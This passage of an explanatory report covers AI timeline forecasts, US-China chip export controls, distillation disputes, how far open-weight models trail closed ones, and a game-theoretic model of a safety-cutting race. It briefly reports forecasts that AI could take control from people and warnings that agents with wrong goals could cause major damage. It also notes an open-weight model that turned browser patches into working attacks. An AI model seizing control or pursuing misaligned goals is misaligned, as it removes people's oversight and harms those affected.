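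In November the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which all of its forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human researchers before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The August and November forecasts both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group had left this condition vague before August, so its earlier dates are not strictly comparable.

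METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The model failed because of the same assumption that, a year earlier, had led the group to move its forecast dates later.

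Several methods in the November update give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because most of them use Anthropic's own figures or METR's interpretation of them. The group had been reassured by similar agreement in August, when three methods gave nearly the same date for automated coding. It admits that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured its existing views, and it has not worked out why its model was wrong.

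### How small differences spread

Forecast dates vary so much because progress compounds. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, would take a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. METR's data support a doubling time of about 3.6 months since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. At the faster rate the increase would take about 20 months, and at the slower rate about 39. Some forecasters also expect each doubling to be quicker than the last.

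The tests may also be easier than real work, and Naam estimates the difference at roughly 30 times. If so, a model would need a horizon of 60,000 hours on the tests to do a year, or 2,000 hours, of real work. Getting from 2,000 to 60,000 hours takes 4.9 more doublings.

| Time per doubling | Months to 2,000 hours on the tests | Months if real work is 30 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 | 38 |
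| 7 months | 39 | 74 |
| 3.6 months, then a tenth shorter each time | 16 | 24 |

Counting from December 2026, the answers run from April 2028 to early 2033, although every forecaster starts from the same 40 hours. The gap between tests and real work adds 18 months in the top row and almost three years in the middle one. It adds only about eight months in the bottom row, because by then the horizon is doubling very quickly. The gap therefore matters much more if growth is steady than if progress keeps accelerating.

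The size of the gap is disputed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that time horizons on tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. That would add four to six months in the top row.

The AI Futures Project prefers to base its forecasts on how much faster AI makes programmers, rather than on time horizons. It assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when they reached 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months and gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about two months, which gives spring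 2027. After the group corrected the surveys for an unusually strong model, they suggest 3.5 months, which gives November 2027.

Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he respected other researchers' judgment, so a disagreement over one survey can change the forecast date by a year. The people answering the survey may also overestimate their own speed, as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial.

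### Why forecasts miss

Some forecasts fail because nobody has defined the event clearly. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation, although the first seems to imply the second. The 2022 tournament's test for AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that it exists, which is easy to resolve but depends on one person's opinion. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Organisations can also drop a milestone that a forecast depends on. AI Digest could not score its question about AI's powers of persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework in April 2025.

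In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists several events that people mix up when they talk about "timelines", including AI taking over AI research, the point after which people can no longer change course, and AI being visibly in control. These events could be months or years apart, so someone who expects the first in 2027 may not disagree with someone who expects the last in 2035.

New methods cause a different kind of error, because extending a past trend can't account for an invention that nobody has made yet. Forecasters can also overreact to a new method, since they have to decide quickly whether it will produce a single jump or permanently faster progress. OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), predictions that transformative AI would arrive soon swept the field in early 2025, but in the second half of the year people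 moved their dates even further out than before reasoning models existed.

Companies also keep their strongest models private, so outsiders base their forecasts on older models and can miss an acceleration like Anthropic's. That acceleration surprised people in the field too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

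Forecasters who talk to one another share mistakes. For example, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly from spending time with people who expected it sooner. The AI Futures Project also gives some weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies, who see private models but have reasons to be optimistic about their own work. Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only when people are wrong in different directions. If everyone relies on the same estimate of algorithmic progress, any error in that estimate will remain in the average.

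### Too slow or too fast?

Forecasts of what AI can do have clearly tended to be too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected what company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

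Cotra has now underestimated AI progress more than once. In January 2026 she made new forecasts for the year, and within weeks she considered them too conservative. Greenblatt expected models' time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked tasks as on METR's tests, and found that they were about 20 times as long.

Forecasts that overestimated the pace of change were mostly about the world outside the laboratory, such as public concern about AI and how soon ordinary engineers would work much faster. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, is an exception, since both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* predicted higher scores than models achieved. Revenue is an exception in the other direction, because even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it.

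Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found the same division in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would lead first to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, but his predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. If AI's course depends more on politics from now on, as Nardo expects, a good record of predicting capabilities will count for less.

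### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI systems now rival professional forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier, Ben Wilson reported in December.

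People underestimated this progress too. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July the best systems were level with skilled forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that this means the difference was too small to measure. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it reasonably objects that the human score was set in 2024 on different questions, and that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where more data helps.

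This may not help much with forecasting AI progress. Bots can quickly find and extrapolate past rates, but the worst errors described above came from trends that changed. AIs are also weaker at conditional questions, such as what would happen to AI progress if chip sales stopped, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### What people expected at the end of 2026

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the most alarmed of the well-known forecasters. According to thezvi, Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause until their safety methods are much better. The AI Futures Project's dates are close to this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

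NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) gives part of Clark's reasoning. A new test from P-Zero Research compares AI with 24 human experts on choosing and interpreting experiments in eight real AI development tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost, and scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. But the test supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure how well AI chooses what to work on, and OpenAI's researchers think they still do that better than agents.

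thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at less than 50%, though not much less, and would be surprised but not shocked if it had not arrived by the end of 2028. Opinion also varied within the AI Futures Project before METR's report. In August its three forecasters each gave a range of dates for automated coding that they thought had an 80% chance of being right. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Their early dates almost coincided. They disagreed about how long it might take if something went wrong.

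The sceptics mostly accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that the improvement carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records from OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening. Greenblatt thinks the gap is small and does not seem to be growing quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on organisations rather than models. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away and, as Epoch AI notes, thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is.

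Company records should show during 2027 which view is more accurate. If the AI Futures Project is right, agents will complete most of the longer research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them, and the time horizon at 80% reliability, which hardly changed between March and October, will start to rise quickly. If Naam is right, that horizon will stay well under a working day even as benchmark scores keep rising.

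## How has competition between the United States and China changed the pace?

American limits on chip sales have slowed Chinese AI companies, but the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by only about three to seven months. It is harder to tell whether the rivalry has sped up American companies, because their fast-growing revenue would probably have led them to spend heavily anyway.

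In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The two governments have different ideas of how a country wins. American officials focus on staying ahead in the most capable models and the chips they depend on. China's government wants those too, but it has also set national targets for getting AI into everyday use.

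### Inventing AI or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studies three industrial revolutions and finds that the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely became the next leading economy. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* gives his reasoning. One country can rarely keep a foundational technology such as electricity to itself, so countries differ mainly in how many of their firms learn to use it. That depends on schools and training that teach engineering skills to many people. Such institutions also help the makers of a technology share information with the industries that use it, and vice versa, which eases the coordination problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

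Ding contrasts this with the "leading sector" theory, in which a country becomes powerful by dominating the fastest-growing new industries and therefore needs brilliant inventors and advanced laboratories. Japan seemed to fit that theory in the late twentieth century, when many commentators expected its lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics to threaten American economic leadership. Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with American ones in productivity growth, but industries that used it intensively lagged far behind, which helps explain why Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

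AI's effect on output depends as much on how widely workers use it as on how much it helps with each task. A country with weaker models can therefore gain more than its rival if it uses them more widely.

AI may not follow the historical pattern. The technologies in Ding's three revolutions did not do research on their own successors, so a country that was a few months ahead could not use that head start to widen its lead. If AI speeds up its own development strongly enough, a country with a small lead could widen it. AI might also do some of the work of adapting firms to AI, in which case a country would need fewer trained engineers.

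In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a guideline called "AI Plus", which covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation (China Daily, *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors*, 2025). It aims for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and what it calls new-generation intelligent terminals to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst*, 2025). However, the government has given no guidance on how it will measure penetration (United States Studies Centre, *Intelligent everything*). Officials could therefore meet the target by choosing a generous definition. A Chinese government body estimated that more than 700 million people, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according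 to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026).

Ding criticizes both governments' approaches. Central planning can spread high-speed rail, but small and medium-sized firms adopt a general-purpose technology when the market makes it worthwhile. The Soviet Union pioneered inventions but lacked markets that could spread them. American chip controls, in Ding's view, follow leading-sector logic because they are meant to stop inventions from leaking. Ding would prefer the United States to focus on adoption at home, where about a quarter of firms report using AI.

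### Chip policy since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced export controls that barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023. BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers. The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit* reports that Nvidia had more than 90% of the Chinese market before the 2023 rules and that Chinese chips had nearly 41% in 2025.

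By the end of 2024, the aims of US export controls had widened. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes that December's rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Among other things, the rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. A year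 later it had not issued the promised replacement, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

From April 2025 both governments changed course several times over two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the much more powerful H200:

| Date | Step | Aim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US announces a ban on H20 sales to China | Cut off an AI chip that Nvidia could still sell there | In July the US allows the sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
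| Later in 2025 | China's internet regulator bars Chinese firms from buying H20s | Officially, security | The US offers a better chip |
| December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales to selected Chinese customers | Keep Chinese AI on American chips and collect 25% of the revenue | No Chinese firm has bought any by April 2026 |
| May 2026 | China bans imports of some Nvidia chips | Build up Chinese chipmakers | Some H200s get in, but many more wait in Hong Kong |
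| 16 November 2026 | US restricts remote access to advanced chips | Stop Chinese companies renting them abroad | Companies that already rent them out have 90 days to get a licence |

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, set out the arguments at the time over selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Supporters expected Nvidia to reach a huge market, Chinese developers to keep building on American hardware, and Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to lose revenue it needed to catch up. Opponents replied that computing power was the one clear American advantage. In mid-2025 the United States had 74% of the world's AI computing power and China had 14%. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, 1% to 2% of American production. Chinese companies could also link many H200s to rival clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at a higher cost.

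The rule that carried out the decision took effect on 15 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that officials began judging each licence application individually instead of presuming refusal. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), included a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers received, and checks to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

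China's government then became the tighter constraint. In April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that Beijing was steering companies towards domestic chips. In the quarter ending on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The chips in Hong Kong amount to three times Huawei's estimated output for 2025. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

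### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. A new rule reverses this for AI chips, and BIS (2026) says the rule will prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

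Suppliers of controlled chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes more than a set amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of how much calculation a chip can do. Data centres that share work over a network count as one data centre.

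The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while Voice of America puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips. The figures are consistent if Voice of America is counting newer chips that are a little over twice as powerful. Either number of chips is small for training a leading model. A single Chinese internet company obtained 13 times the limit in H200s this year.

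The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese developer, its operator must get American permission for the change, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

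BIS may not have the legal power to restrict remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. A scandal also partly explains the timing. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

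Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express. Reuters reported that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. China's Ministry of Commerce objected that the measures interfere with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The rule is less than three weeks old, so any effect on the quality of Chinese models has yet to appear.

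### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and thriftier training

Smugglers have also supplied Chinese developers. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer this year with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Because these patterns can reveal the type of chip but not its location, they can't distinguish chips smuggled into China from chips rented abroad. A White House official has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of renting Blackwells in Thailand.

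Chinese chips are a growing alternative, mainly for running existing models. In April 2026 the developer DeepSeek released its first model optimised for Huawei's chips. Analysts quoted by Global Times say that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, can already handle many of the jobs companies had planned for H200s. They also admit that China lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, raised its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September, but that figure covers chips of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the supply of the scarce ones used to train AI.

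Developers short of chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 reasoning model at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

By a rough calculation, China's shortage of computing power should put it about eight months behind the United States. The United States had 5.3 times China's computing power in mid-2025, and the leading developers' effective compute grew about 12-fold a year up to 2024. The estimate assumes that Chinese training runs are 5.3 times smaller than American ones but use equally good algorithms, so that China trails by the time the leaders take to grow 5.3-fold. Each further halving of China's relative computing power would add a little over three months.

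Most estimates of the actual gap are shorter than eight months. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and chips rented in Southeast Asia do not count towards China's 14%. American officials say another reason is that Chinese companies have copied American models.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any written reasoning, and trains its own model to respond similarly. This is much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid when the purpose is to build a competitor.

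In April 2026 the White House accused China of an "industrial-scale" campaign to exploit American AI. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six companies of taking part, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and Alibaba, The Next Web reported that month. China's government called the accusations unfounded. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The two replies are consistent, since a company can use a standard technique without doing what the agencies allege.

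Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. One unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published evidence that would settle this. American companies have made distillation harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning, and DeepSeek is having trouble as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If Chinese models had then fallen behind while the supply of chips stayed the same, the likely cause would have been reduced distillation. But the United States tightened the rules on renting chips only weeks later, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

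### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take the best open-weight model, which for most of the past two years has been Chinese, and look back to the day when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI used its own capabilities index and a version of it for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated post on LessWrong, combined 17 benchmarks. The results differ a good deal:

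| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general capability | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
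| *How far behind are open models?* | eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the difference comes from the measurement date. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown by 29 days without any change in the models. It will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

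A gap measured in months can also look different from the same gap measured in points. Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four months and 8 points on average in the first part of this year. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures are consistent if closed models had recently jumped ahead, because a jump immediately puts the follower many points behind, even though the leader was at the follower's level only a few months earlier.

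The gap also depends on the type of test, and is about four months longer on private tests. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or the answers can end up in its training data. Neither can easily happen with a private test, which would explain the difference. Some developers may also deliberately limit their models' hacking ability. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in October, and the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

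None of these numbers measures the gap between the two countries exactly. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trails the best closed models by 177 days on Raschka's measure, so some of the gap between open and closed models has nothing to do with China. American companies certainly have better models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. Raschka notes that the American companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

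Tom's Hardware reports predictions that the gap between the best American and Chinese models will grow to as much as nine months. Estimates so far show no clear trend. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The best American models also improved faster than usual in that time, so Chinese developers had to speed up too to stay only a few months behind.

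### What released weights change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it, so the model's lag behind the best models is roughly how long the best capabilities take to reach other users. Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

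Open weights help AI spread for reasons other than price, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) lists several. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and the developer cannot later change it or switch it off. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company could still use such a model. In Ding's terms, Chinese developers who publish their weights are spreading a general-purpose technology through other countries' economies as well as their own.

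The drawback of open weights is that nobody can take them back. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A company that sells access to a closed model can block such requests, but users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and some models have few safeguards in the first place. The safety organisation SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American company that delays releasing a dangerous capability therefore gives defenders only a few months to prepare, unless Chinese developers fall further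 behind or hold the capability back, as Moonshot did.

### Has rivalry sped AI up or slowed it down?

Rivalry has probably sped up the spread of AI around the world and delayed the strongest Chinese models. Its effect on the strongest American models is much less certain.

The case that competition with China has sped up American AI development rests partly on politics. Trump has treated AI as a contest with China, and he dismissed warnings of existential danger as "a hoax" when Anthropic's chief executive called for new guardrails in October. But the absence of rules speeds companies up only if rules would have slowed them down, and the largest American developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to hurry. Export controls on chips may have a more direct effect. Manufacturers cannot make enough of the best chips to meet demand, so a chip that Nvidia may not sell in China can go to an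 American data centre instead. The controls then mostly move computing power from China to the United States. The exception is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which nobody is using at the moment.

In China, competition has most clearly sped up chipmaking, because US export controls gave domestic manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This makes China less dependent on American suppliers, but developers who have to train on weaker chips gain nothing in the short run.

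The chip shortage may also help explain why Chinese companies publish the weights of so many models. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can let them run the model on their own hardware. If so, the export controls that slowed the training of Chinese models also helped those models spread.

The evidence of a slowdown is stronger. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is what currently limits China, and that its other supposed advantages matter less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use for AI without chips. Chinese researchers are also not returning home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American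 salaries, and their researchers have less computing power to test new ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

Another cause besides chips is that Chinese start-ups have much less access to capital, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Export controls do not explain this difference. Even with as many chips as the United States, a country with far less money to spend on them would still have smaller training runs.

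Splitting the supply chain creates some extra work for both sides. DeepSeek has had to move its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, which takes engineers' time away from improving models. In robotics, the United States depends on China, which controls roughly 80% of several critical parts of the supply chain for humanoid robots. China's restrictions on magnet exports have already affected Tesla's robot project.

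The controls may only now be taking full effect. Companies keep using chips for years, so a developer that stocked up before a ban or rented chips abroad could train its next model almost as before. But each generation of models needs several times more computing power than the last. CNBC reported in late November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between the United States and China through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times that the gap could last for some time, but he expected China to do at least as well in making AI cheap enough for wide use.

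### Countries in between

The United States and China together had 88% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025, leaving 12% for everyone else, including Europe. European firms can download Chinese open-weight models and run them without depending on an American provider, but the remote-access rule also covers data centres in Europe. An operator in Frankfurt now needs a licence from Washington to rent a large cluster of American chips to a Chinese company. The rule most affects countries that host data centres for foreign customers. Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and Bloomberg has reported that Asian data centres now have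 spare computing capacity. The United Arab Emirates has fared better, since BIS eased its controls on exports there in July 2026.

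## Why does rivalry make the course of AI harder to forecast?

Rivalry makes AI harder to forecast because competitors set their speed partly by guessing what the others will do, and they can change their minds within weeks. Extending a trend works while its causes continue as before. Compute, one of the main causes of AI progress, grows because people decide to buy more of it, and they watch their rivals when deciding.

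Suppose two companies are planning next year's compute. Each will triple it if it expects the other to triple, and double it if it expects the other to double. Both outcomes are stable, as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, where a chipmaker and its customers could settle on both investing or both holding back. Three years of tripling would give the companies 27 times as much compute, while three years of doubling would give them eight times as much. A forecaster cannot tell from past data which will happen, because the same companies with the same money could do either.

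A forecast can also change what happens. If a respected forecaster predicts tripling and both companies believe it, both will triple. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and warned that within six to 12 months powerful agents with the wrong goals could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If companies slow down because they believe him, the damage may never happen, and nobody will know whether it would have happened otherwise.

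### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

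Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know these numbers, and e is 1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − 0.4. Winning is then worth almost s − 0.4 to the follower and losing is worth nothing, so the follower will undercut the leader whenever s is above 0.4. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4 and still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If the follower's capability were 1.3, the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

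With no rival, the leader would take every precaution and score 0.4 instead of 1.0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, treats capability as how quickly a team could develop the AI without precautions. On that reading, a close rival makes the leader two and a half times as fast. A forecaster who knew the leader's staff and chips but nothing about the follower would badly misjudge the pace.

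Teams that know less are more careful. Suppose µ is 2, e is still 1 and neither team knows any capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins about 55% of the time, but its AI works in only 90% of those cases, so its chance of success falls from 50% to about 49%. Neither team gains by taking fewer precautions, so both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

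The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger µ. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. The percentages are not estimates of real danger, since nobody knows µ or e for actual AI companies.

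The model is much simpler than the real race. In the model, each team chooses only once, so it cannot respond to its rivals. Only first place counts, although in reality Chinese developers a few months behind still attract users. The model also treats all teams as feeling the same enmity and a disaster as hurting everyone equally. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refinements such as vaguer information and a race that unfolds over time.

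Later researchers changed several of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers compete over many rounds, so a short race can differ from one that lasts for decades. Safe developers have higher costs and move more slowly. The risk falls only on developers who ignore safety, so the model is a better fit for a company's product failure than for a disaster that affects everybody.

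### When racing and restraint are both stable

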